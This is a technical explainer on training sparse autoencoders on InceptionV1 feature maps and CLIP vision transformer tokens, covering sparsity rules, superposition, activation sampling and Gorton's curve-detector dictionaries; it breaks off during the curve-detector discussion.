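# Sparse dictionaries on convolutional feature maps and on vision transformer tokens

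## Feature maps, patch tokens and sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the activations inside a larger network as sums of a few learned directions. Researchers train it on the activations of a finished model, without labels, and then examine the inputs that make each direction active. They hope that each direction will represent one property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle or a patch of fur in an image model. The method needs only a network whose layers output lists of numbers. The two main designs for image models arrange these lists differently. A convolutional network arranges them in a grid that follows the layout of the image. A vision transformer keeps one list for each square patch of the image, and usually an extra one for the whole image.

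Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned sparse codes for natural images in 1996, and *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites their work as the start of unsupervised sparse representation learning. The move to language models sped up in 2023, when Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find interpretable directions in transformers.

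### Convolutional networks and InceptionV1

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter is a block of weights that spans, for instance, 3 by 3 positions and all the input's channels. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the input values they cover, sums the products and applies a nonlinearity, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each filter produces one number per position, and these numbers form a channel. The channels together make up the feature map, a grid with a height, a width and a depth. The values of all channels at a single position form an activation vector. Because the same filters run over every position, a channel computes the same thing everywhere, apart from effects at the border, so researchers can pool activation vectors from many positions into one training set.

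The receptive field of a position is the region of the input image that can affect its activation vector. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width $r$ for a chain of $L$ layers:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Strides multiply across layers, so a filter of modest width late in the network covers a large area of the image.

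InceptionV1 is the convolutional network on which most of the early work on interpreting individual neurons took place. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built it for the ImageNet competition of 2014, where it had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes; their competition entry bore the name GoogLeNet. It takes images 224 pixels wide and has 22 layers with weights. The first few are ordinary convolutions and pooling steps (a pooling step keeps the largest value in a small window). After them come the Inception modules, which run several filter sizes side by side. One branch applies 1×1 filters, another 3×3 filters, a third 5×5 filters, and a fourth applies max pooling followed by 1×1 filters. All four work on the same grid, so the module can stack their channels into one feature map, which the next module reads whole. The first two modules, which interpretability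 researchers call mixed3a and mixed3b, divide their channels like this:

| Layer | Grid | 1×1 branch | 3×3 branch | 5×5 branch | Pooling branch | Total channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 64 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 128 | 192 | 96 | 64 | 480 |

Large filters over many channels require a lot of computation, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches first reduce the number of channels with a layer of 1×1 filters. In mixed3b, the 5×5 filters take 32 channels as input instead of the 256 that mixed3a outputs. Every convolution in the network, including these reductions, is followed by a ReLU.

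With the filter sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list, the formula gives a receptive field 27 pixels wide just before mixed3a. The strides up to that point multiply to 8, so each 5×5 filter adds 4 × 8 = 32 pixels, which makes the receptive field 59 pixels wide at mixed3a and 91 at mixed3b. These widths are upper limits on the region that influences a unit. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian, and that the pixels with real influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

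### Vision transformers and CLIP

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision transformer that first cuts the image into square patches. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The model flattens each patch into a list of its pixel values and maps the list linearly to a vector of fixed width $D$, the patch token. It then puts a learned vector, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence and adds a learned position embedding to every token. Without the position embeddings, the model would have no record of where each patch came from.

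A stack of identical blocks follows. Writing $z_\ell$ for all the tokens after block $\ell$, each block performs two updates:

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell))$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token. MSA is multi-head self-attention, which gives every token weighted sums of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on their contents. The MLP is a two-layer network that processes each token separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the token, and this running sum is the residual stream. Its width stays the same from the first block to the last, at 768 in the Base model and 1,024 in the Large one. In InceptionV1, by contrast, the grid shrinks from 112×112 to 7×7 between the early and late layers, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 1,024.

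A convolutional layer combines information only from nearby positions, while attention can carry information between any two patches, even in the first block of a vision transformer. Once attention has acted on a patch token, the token still corresponds to the square it started from, but its receptive field is the whole image.

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a way of training an image encoder, and the vision transformers that came out of it are the ones that matter most here. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Given a batch of $N$ pairs, the encoders turn image $i$ into a vector $u_i$ and text $j$ into a vector $v_j$. The similarity score is $s_{ij} = e^{t}\cos(u_i, v_j)$,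 where $t$ is a learned temperature. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term rewards the model for matching each image to the right text, and the second for matching each text to the right image. Each batch has 32,768 pairs, so each image has one right text and 32,767 wrong ones. In the transformer versions, the image vector comes from the CLS token at the last layer, so patch tokens affect the loss only through the information that attention moves from them into the CLS token.

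CLIP is a training method that Radford and colleagues applied to five convolutional networks (ResNet variants) and three vision transformers. A comparison between InceptionV1 and a CLIP transformer therefore varies the training task and the data as well as the architecture.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes one activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, from a grid position in a convolutional layer or from a single token in a transformer. Its encoder computes $m$ feature activations, where $m$ is usually larger than $d$, and its decoder turns them back into an estimate of $x$:

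$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vectors $d_i$ are the columns of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ and make up the dictionary. A feature is one of these vectors paired with its activation $f_i$. Training reduces the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ while some rule keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applies this decomposition to grid positions of InceptionV1. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to patch tokens from the residual streams of CLIP and of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without text.

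Two numbers describe a sparse dictionary, its expansion factor and its L0. The expansion factor is $m/d$, the number of features divided by the width of the activation vectors. One of the CLIP dictionaries of Stevens and colleagues has 24,576 features on activation vectors of width 768, so its expansion factor is 32. L0 is the average number of features active on one activation vector.

Older dictionary-learning algorithms search for the best sparse combination separately for every vector. Bricken and colleagues tried several and chose the SAE instead, partly because it scales to billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger search might recover structure that the network's own simple layers cannot access. The worked example below shows the drawback of the SAE's simpler encoder.

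The oldest of the three common sparsity rules adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |f_i|$, to the loss. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. L1 replaces L0, which offers no gradient to train on, but it is an imperfect substitute because it penalises the size of an activation as well as its presence. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that it therefore shrinks all positive activations towards zero. An SAE could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every decoder column. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding each decoder column $d_i$ at length one, and Gorton by scaling each activation by the length of its decoder column.

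Gao and colleagues dropped the L1 penalty and adopted TopK, a rule that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error, usually plus a small term to discourage dead features (those that never fire). TopK fixes L0 in advance, whereas an L1 penalty requires trial and error with $\lambda$. Its drawback is that every vector gets the same number of features, whether it comes from a blank patch of sky or a crowded street.

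*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosens TopK's limit of $k$ active features per vector by keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ vectors. The average is still $k$, but single vectors can have more or fewer. In one of the paper's dictionaries, some vectors had a single active feature and others had more than 80. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace this rule with a fixed threshold, so that a vector's code doesn't depend on the other vectors in its batch. They estimate the threshold by averaging the smallest value kept in each of many batches. With an L0 of 32, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, better than TopK did. They did not test whether people find the features easier to interpret. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs.

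### A worked example

Take activation vectors with two entries and a dictionary of three unit-length directions:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad d_3 = (-0.6,\ -0.8)$$

The expansion factor is 1.5. Both biases are zero, and the encoder's rows are the same three directions, so each value before the ReLU is the dot product of $x$ with one direction.

Let $x_A = (1, 0)$. The obvious description is feature 1 at strength 1, but infinitely many others also reproduce $x_A$ exactly. For example, the activations (2.2, 1, 1) do, because $1.2\,d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the L1 penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $4.2\lambda$ for the second, so training with the penalty favors the first. The penalty also causes the shrinkage. If only feature 1 is active, at strength $a$, the loss is $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a =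 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best activation is 0.9, although the true strength is 1.

For $x_A$, the encoder's dot products are (1, −0.6, −0.6). The ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero and leaves feature 1 at the right strength.

Now let $x_B = (2, 8)$, which equals $8d_1 + 10d_2$. The dot products are (2, 5.2, −7.6). The ReLU again removes feature 3, but the other two values are far too small. Because $d_1$ and $d_2$ point partly against each other, each reduces the other's dot product, giving 8 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 and 10 − 0.6 × 8 = 5.2. A trained encoder would have better weights than these, but no single linear map followed by a ReLU can recover every mixture of two of these three directions. This kind of interference is the drawback of using an SAE encoder, which takes little compute.

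Put $x_A$ and $x_B$ in one batch and set $k = 1$:

| Rule | Activations for $x_A$ | Activations for $x_B$ | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU alone | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 5.2, 0) | 0 and 24.48 |
| TopK | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 5.2, 0) | 0 and 40.96 |
| BatchTopK | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 5.2, 0) | 1 and 24.48 |

TopK keeps one feature per vector, so it drops feature 1 from $x_B$. BatchTopK keeps the two largest values in the batch, both of which belong to $x_B$, so it keeps no features for $x_A$. This lowers the total error from 40.96 to 25.48 but raises the error on $x_A$, the weaker vector.

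### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and privileged bases

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. In a convolutional network, "neuron" means a channel, and the standard example is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The Circuits project, which began with *Zoom In* (2020) and tried to explain InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, found many polysemantic neurons, and Gorton describes them as a roadblock for the project. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites earlier work, from 2013, in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the neurons of vision models no easier to interpret than random linear combinations of neurons.

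Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using overlapping directions. Features here are directions that the network itself uses and that a dictionary is supposed to recover. The three directions in the plane above would be an example. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, so the overlaps in a wide layer can be much smaller than in that example. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five artificial features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two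 pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, in a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active together, so their overlap causes less interference. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from these toy models to real networks.

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one neuron, which either fires or stays silent, and four equally common inputs that never occur together, each requiring a different prediction. If the neuron fires for only one input, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no features overlap.

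A privileged basis is a coordinate system that the architecture itself singles out. A layer's coordinates are arbitrary if rotating them, and building the opposite rotation into the weights that read the layer, leaves the model's function unchanged. The channels of InceptionV1 are privileged because the ReLU acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change which values it cuts off. The hidden units inside a transformer's MLP blocks are privileged for a similar reason. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since the blocks read from it and write to it through arbitrary linear maps. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for directions in a privileged basis, so it makes sense to ask whether a channel of InceptionV1 is a polysemantic neuron, but not whether coordinate 300 of a CLIP patch token is one. A privileged basis encourages features to align with single neurons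 but does not guarantee that they will.

Trained transformers depart somewhat from this theory. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a language model with 200 million parameters and found that a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. The pattern vanished under a random rotation, so it was tied to those particular coordinates. Their experiments ruled out layer normalisation as the cause and gave evidence against rounding error. That left the Adam optimiser as the most likely cause, because it rescales the update of each weight separately. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation, reporting that a small language model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam showed no such basis. Both experiments used language models, but Radford and colleagues also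 trained CLIP with Adam, so the coordinates of its residual stream may be less arbitrary than the architecture alone would suggest.

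## Choosing and sampling the activations

An SAE takes one vector at a time, but a single photograph produces 784 activation vectors in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer and at least 50 tokens in a CLIP transformer. Researchers must choose which of these to train on, and a rule that works for one architecture can fail for the other. The choice matters because an SAE learns directions that help it reconstruct its training vectors, so it is unlikely to learn a direction that those vectors rarely contain.

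### One dictionary for every position

Let $x_p$ be the activation vector at grid position $p$, and let $f_i(p)$ be the activation of feature $i$ there. Running the SAE's encoder at every position amounts to a convolution with 1×1 filters, because each row of the encoder matrix spans one position and all $d$ channels, and the same weights apply at every position. The decoder is a second 1×1 convolution, from $m$ features back to $d$ channels. With an expansion factor of 8, the encoder turns mixed3b's 28×28×480 activations into 3,840 maps of size 28×28, one for each feature. If the activations shift by one position, the feature maps shift with them.

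Sharing one dictionary across positions suits a convolutional network, whose channels already compute the same function at every position except near the border. It suits a vision transformer slightly less well. The SAE processes each token separately with the same weights, as the transformer's own MLP does, but every token also carries a position embedding, which the dictionary has to reconstruct along with the visual content. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which trains SAEs at every layer of three vision transformers, reports features that respond to a certain row, column or patch regardless of what the image shows. These features are most sharply tied to position in the early layers.

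### Dictionary elements with spatial extent

A 1×1 dictionary has no single element for a pattern that stretches over several positions. Convolutional sparse coding, an older method, does. Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, wrote each channel $X_c$ of an image as a sum of sparse maps $z_k$, each convolved with a small filter $F_{k,c}$:

$$X_c \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k * F_{k,c}$$

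They used 7×7 filters and minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the values in the maps. Suppose a pattern occupies three neighbouring positions, with vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$. A convolutional dictionary can store $(a, b, c)$ as one element and describe the pattern with one active value. A 1×1 SAE needs at least one active feature at each of the three positions, and its code does not record that the three belong together.

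Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, provide the terms for an exact comparison. In one dimension, if every filter is $n$ positions long, the coefficients that can affect a given window of $n$ positions lie within a stretch of $2n-1$ positions, which they call a stripe. A stripe holds $(2n-1)m$ coefficients, and Papyan and colleagues measure sparsity by the number of active ones in the fullest stripe. Setting $n = 1$ reduces the stripe to the $m$ coefficients at one position. Stripes then no longer overlap, and the problem splits into a separate one for each activation vector, which is the problem an SAE solves. (L0 takes the average over vectors, where Papyan and colleagues take the maximum.)

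Splitting the feature map into separate vectors lets SAEs run with little compute. With filters that span several positions, neighbouring coefficients contribute to the same values, so the solver has to find all of them together. The method of Zeiler and colleagues has no encoder and runs an optimisation for each image. In 2010 this took 2.5 seconds for the first layer of their model on a 150 by 150 image and 55 seconds for the third. An SAE needs one matrix multiplication and a ReLU per vector, and it can train on shuffled vectors from unrelated images.

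Coding each small patch of pixels separately also has drawbacks. Zeiler and colleagues compared their method with one that did this, and found that the patch codes changed abruptly as the window slid across an edge. A second layer stacked on those codes learned little more than larger versions of the first layer's edge filters, whereas the second layer in their own method learned corners, junctions and curves. Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition*, similarly argued that coding overlapping patches in isolation gives highly redundant codes.

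Both groups learned their first filters from pixels, so their results carry over only in part to the inside of a trained network. The redundancy probably carries over. Neighbouring positions in mixed3b are 8 pixels apart and have receptive fields 91 pixels wide, so they share 83 columns of pixels, and one curve in the image can activate the same feature at several positions. The number of active values in an image is therefore a poor measure of how many things it contains. The abrupt changes should be less of a problem with a plain ReLU encoder, because a small change in its input changes its output only slightly. With TopK, a feature can still drop out suddenly when another overtakes it.

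There is also less reason to give dictionary elements spatial extent in a deep layer than on pixels, because each activation vector already combines information from a wide area. A 3×3 element over mixed3b's channels would have 4,320 numbers instead of 480. A CLS token has no spatial neighbours, so a spatial dictionary could not cover all of a transformer's tokens.

A convolutional autoencoder can also enforce sparsity across positions. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) describes one that keeps only the largest value in each feature map during training and sets the others to zero. Each feature is then active at one position per image, so 3,840 features would give 3,840 active values. TopK with $k = 32$ at each of mixed3b's 784 positions would allow 25,088 active values, and a feature could be active at any number of positions, including none. The winner-take-all rule is suited to features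 that occur somewhere in every image, which is unlikely for a feature that detects dog snouts.

### Which part of the layer, and which tokens

In InceptionV1, the vector at a position can include the channels of the whole layer or of only one branch. Training on one branch takes much less compute because, at a fixed expansion factor, the number of weights in an SAE grows with the square of the vector's width. A dictionary for all 480 channels of mixed3b has 25 times as many weights as one for the 96 channels of its 5×5 branch. Gorton trained on single branches to save compute, expecting each feature to be in the branch whose filter size suited it best.

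However, the next module takes all the channels together as input, so a feature's direction can span several branches. An SAE trained on one branch gets only the part of the direction inside that branch. It cannot distinguish two features that differ only in other branches, and it misses any feature with no weight in its own. In Gorton's later dictionaries for all of mixed3b, many features are spread over several branches, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) trained on whole layers for that reason. Training on whole layers seems the better default where compute allows.

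A pooled vector combines all positions into one. If the SAE's reconstruction holds at each of $N$ positions, averaging gives

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} x_p \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} f_i(p)\Big)\, d_i$$

The average over all positions contains every feature that fires anywhere in the image, at its mean strength. This makes the code less sparse and nearly erases features that fire at only a few positions. A feature that fires at strength 10 at one of 784 positions has a strength of about 0.013 in the average, so an SAE trained on such vectors could ignore it with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The average also doesn't record where each feature fired. But it gives just one vector per image, and it suits questions about the image as a whole.

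CLIP takes its summary of an image from the CLS token, which attention fills selectively, so the dilution in this formula does not necessarily apply to it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) list earlier work that ran SAEs on CLIP's pooled embeddings, for example to steer image generators and build classifiers out of named concepts. The summary is the natural input for those uses because CLIP compares it with text. Patch tokens are better for finding where in the image a feature fires, although attention may have brought some of a token's content from elsewhere. Ro and colleagues trained on patch tokens. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did too, using 8,192 features on single patch vectors of width 768.

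An SAE can also train on every token. The SAEs in the residual replacement study use the CLS token, all patch tokens and, in DINOv2, the register tokens (extra learned tokens that belong to no patch). One dictionary then covers the whole residual stream, so a feature has the same dictionary entry whether it appears in the CLS token or in a patch. But the CLS token is only one of 50 tokens in a CLIP transformer with 32-pixel patches, and one of 257 with 14-pixel patches on the same image. The dictionary will therefore mostly describe patches unless training gives the CLS token extra weight.

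### Which layer

The kinds of features found vary with layer depth. For the residual replacement study, people labelled 6,600 features across the layers of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects and other semantic content were common in later ones. One feature at the first layer of the supervised model detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner falls within a single patch. A feature several layers later responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

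Earlier research can guide the choice of layer in InceptionV1. Gorton focused on curve detectors, many of which are in mixed3b, because they are probably the best understood neurons in the network, so an SAE's features can be checked against them. Depth also reduces the number of vectors per image in a convolutional network, because the grid shrinks, but not in a transformer.

Before the first block of a CLIP transformer, the CLS token is the same vector for every image, so an SAE trained on it there would have nothing to learn. After the last block, CLIP doesn't use the patch tokens, because it computes the image vector from the CLS token alone. Ro and colleagues took their patch tokens from the final layer. If these are the outputs of the last block, features learned from them can describe what the tokens contain, and a separately trained classifier can use them, but changing them would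 not change CLIP's image vector. Someone who wants to alter CLIP's behaviour through its patch tokens has to choose an earlier layer.

### How many vectors there are

ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images. With an input 224 pixels wide, the counts are as follows, with storage at two bytes per number:

| Source | Vectors per image | Width | Vectors over ImageNet | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
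| InceptionV1 mixed3b, whole layer | 28 × 28 = 784 | 480 | 1.00 billion | 963 GB |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, patch tokens | 7 × 7 = 49 | 768 | 62.7 million | 96 GB |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, patch tokens | 16 × 16 = 256 | 1,024 | 328 million | 671 GB |
| Either CLIP model, CLS token | 1 | 768 or 1,024 | 1.28 million | 2.0 or 2.6 GB |

In the names of the CLIP models, B and L stand for Base and Large, and the number is the patch width in pixels. For each image, ViT-B/32 produces a sixteenth as many patch vectors as mixed3b has grid positions, so two dictionaries "trained on all of ImageNet" can have very different amounts of training data.

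The vectors are less varied than their raw counts suggest, especially in mixed3b, where neighbouring vectors come from nearly the same pixels. Ten vectors from each of a thousand images will usually cover more kinds of content than all 784 vectors from each of thirteen images. This is a reason to take a few positions from every image, as most of these projects did. Gorton and Bozoukov each took ten per image, or 12.8 million over the training set. Gorton trained on 5 billion activations and Bozoukov on about a billion, so if the positions stayed fixed, Gorton used each vector hundreds of times and Bozoukov about 80 times. Ro and colleagues took four patch tokens per image, or about 5 million in total.

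Because neighbouring positions are similar, the test is also too easy if a random split of the vectors puts one position in the training set and the position beside it in the test set. The aircraft study avoids this by splitting the images first.

### Sampling by magnitude

Ro and colleagues picked their four patch tokens at random. Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to the magnitude of their activations, because most positions in InceptionV1, such as those on backgrounds, produce small activations, and modelling them would take a lot of compute. Bozoukov kept only the ten vectors with the largest norms in each image, also to skip backgrounds.

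These rules change what the SAE learns as well as what it costs. Take one image with $N$ positions, and let $r_p = \|x_p\|$ be the magnitude at position $p$, $\bar{r}$ the average magnitude in that image and $\ell(x_p)$ the SAE's loss on that vector. Uniform sampling minimises the plain average of the losses. Drawing position $p$ with probability $r_p / \sum_q r_q$ gives an expected loss of

$$\sum_{p} \frac{r_p}{\sum_q r_q}\,\ell(x_p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} \frac{r_p}{\bar{r}}\,\ell(x_p)$$

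Each vector's loss now has a weight of $r_p/\bar{r}$. A vector with three times the average magnitude counts three times as much, and one with a tenth of it counts a tenth as much. The comparison is with the rest of the same image, since every image contributes ten vectors however strong or weak its activations are. A weak vector from a dull image can therefore have the same weight as a strong one from a busy image. (The formula assumes independent draws; ten draws that may not repeat a position would soften the weights slightly.)

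Squared error already favours large vectors. Write the reconstruction error as $r_p^2 e_p$, where $e_p$ is the error as a fraction of the vector's squared length. Uniform sampling then gives the relative error $e_p$ a weight of $r_p^2$, and sampling by magnitude raises this to $r_p^3/\bar{r}$. Suppose an image has 90 background positions with magnitude 1 and 10 foreground positions with magnitude 9, and the SAE makes the same relative error on all of them:

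| Sampling rule | Foreground share of the samples | Foreground share of the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 90% |
| Proportional to magnitude | 50% | 98.8% |
| Ten largest norms | 100% | 100% |

The background was a small part of the objective even under uniform sampling, so Gorton's saving looks reasonable. Keeping only the vectors with the largest norms is riskier, because the SAE never trains on background vectors but will be applied to hundreds of them when someone runs it over the full grid to map where a feature fires. The ten vectors with the largest norms may also be next to each other on one object, which would make the sample less varied.

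With an L1 penalty or TopK, reweighting doesn't change the best code for a vector under a fixed dictionary, because it multiplies that vector's whole loss, including any penalty. It only shifts the dictionary and the encoder towards large vectors. With BatchTopK, however, the vectors in a batch share a fixed number of nonzero code entries. A batch full of large vectors raises the smallest value that is kept, so the fixed threshold that replaces BatchTopK after training may be too high for ordinary positions.

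Sampling also distorts any statistic measured on the sample. Under sampling by magnitude, a feature's firing rate in the sample equals its rate over all positions multiplied by the average of $r_p/\bar{r}$ at the positions where it fires. In the example above, $\bar{r}$ is 1.8, so a feature that fires only on the foreground appears five times as common as it is, and one that fires only on the background appears a little over half as common. L0 can shift in the same way. Readers therefore need to know the sampling rule to interpret a count of dead features.

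Importance weighting is a standard way to keep the saving without changing the objective. It multiplies each sampled loss by $\bar{r}/r_p$, which cancels the weight in the formula. The expected loss is then the plain average over positions again, while most of the compute still goes to strong activations. No similar reweighting can correct the rule that keeps the ten largest norms, because that rule never selects the other positions.

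### Why the same rule could fail in a transformer

In InceptionV1, the magnitude of an activation vector is a fair guide to its content. A vector is small when few channels detect their patterns, and a small vector also has little effect on the next layer because a convolution's response grows in proportion to its input. In a vision transformer, magnitude is a poor guide to both content and effect. Layer normalisation rescales each token before a block processes it, so doubling a token's length leaves the normalised token essentially unchanged. Some of the longest tokens are also in the background. Ro and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that these outlier tokens appear mainly in redundant patches with little information of their own.

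Sampling by norm could therefore have the opposite effect in a transformer from the one it has in InceptionV1. A rule meant to skip the background would select background patches whose content is mostly not about their own part of the image. This is an untested inference. Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov tried the rule on a transformer, and Ro and colleagues sampled at random. The size of the effect would depend on the norms. Suppose that 5 of 196 patch tokens are outliers with a norm of 100 and the rest have a norm of 30. Uniform sampling would draw outliers 2.6% of the time and sampling by magnitude would draw them 8% of the time, but under Bozoukov's rule they would fill half of the ten places.

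The SAEs of Ro and colleagues did not need the extra examples. On the Base CLIP model with 16-pixel patches, they left 9.9% of the variance unexplained over all tokens and 2.1% on outlier tokens, even though outlier tokens used about 13 active features each, against an average of 30. On the Large model with 14-pixel patches, the figures were 17.6% and 4.2%. Part of this gap may arise because squared error gives more weight to long vectors. Outlier tokens may also resemble one another, which would make them easy to reconstruct. Either way, sampling by norm would add examples of the tokens that are already reconstructed best and remove examples of ordinary patches, which are reconstructed worse.

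## Training dictionaries on InceptionV1

Gorton's dictionaries cover the first five layers of InceptionV1, which are three ordinary convolutions (conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2) followed by mixed3a and mixed3b. By 2020 the Circuits project had sorted the neurons in these layers into families, such as edge detectors and curve detectors, so Gorton could compare many SAE features with neurons that people had already described.

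### The recipe for the early layers

All five SAEs use the L1 penalty, with these settings:

| Layer | Channels used | Expansion factor | Features | L1 coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | all 64 | 2 | 128 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| conv2d1 | all 64 | 4 | 256 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| conv2d2 | all 192 | 4 | 768 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3a | 128 of 256 (3×3 branch) | 8 | 1,024 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 (5×5 branch) | 8 | 768 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

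Each dictionary's feature count is the layer's channel count times the expansion factor, for a total of 2,944 features. The values of λ are hard to interpret on their own because their effect depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in a layer quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty, so the same λ would produce less sparse codes. Gorton reports neither the scale of the activations nor the L0 of any dictionary, so we can't tell from these settings how many features were active at a typical position.

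The stated length of training is also slightly inconsistent. Gorton took ten positions per image and trained for "approximately 500 epochs" (passes through the data), until the SAE had processed 5 billion activation vectors. At 12.8 million vectors per epoch, 5 billion vectors make about 390 epochs, and 500 epochs would need 6.4 billion. Both figures hold only if the dataset had about a million images. Gorton may have held some images back or rounded loosely, but the difference doesn't affect the results. Each SAE trained on a small part of every image, since ten positions are 1.3% of the grid in mixed3b and 0.08% of the 112×112 grid in conv2d0.

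Gorton combined two methods to find out what a feature responds to. The first was to look at dataset images that activate it. Looking only at the strongest examples can make a feature seem more coherent than it is, so Gorton divided the range from zero to the feature's highest activation into ten equal intervals and drew random examples from each. The second was feature visualisation, which starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the image activates the feature strongly. The resulting image contains only what raises the activation, without the unrelated things that also appear in photographs.

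Gorton also found an error in the copy of InceptionV1 included in Lucent, a popular feature visualisation library. Its local response normalisation, a step in the early layers that rescales activations, differs slightly from the original, and this changes the model's behaviour significantly. Gorton corrected the error so that the SAE features would come from the same network that the Circuits project had studied.

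### Filling gaps among the curve detectors

A curve detector is a neuron that fires when a curve at a certain orientation passes through its receptive field. The Circuits project examined ten of them in mixed3b in detail. Each one responds to curves with a wide range of radii, largely regardless of colour and brightness. As the curve turns away from the neuron's preferred orientation, its activation falls smoothly and that of the neuron tuned to the next orientation rises.

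Photographs rarely contain clean curves at every angle, so the Circuits researchers drew artificial curves, varied their orientation and radius, and recorded each curve detector's activation for every combination. In a radial tuning plot of the results, direction from the centre represents the curve's orientation and distance from the centre represents the strength of the activation. Each detector therefore appears as a lobe pointing towards the orientation that activates it most. The ten detectors are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps at the top of the plot and smaller ones at the bottom. Even spacing would put the lobes 36 degrees apart.

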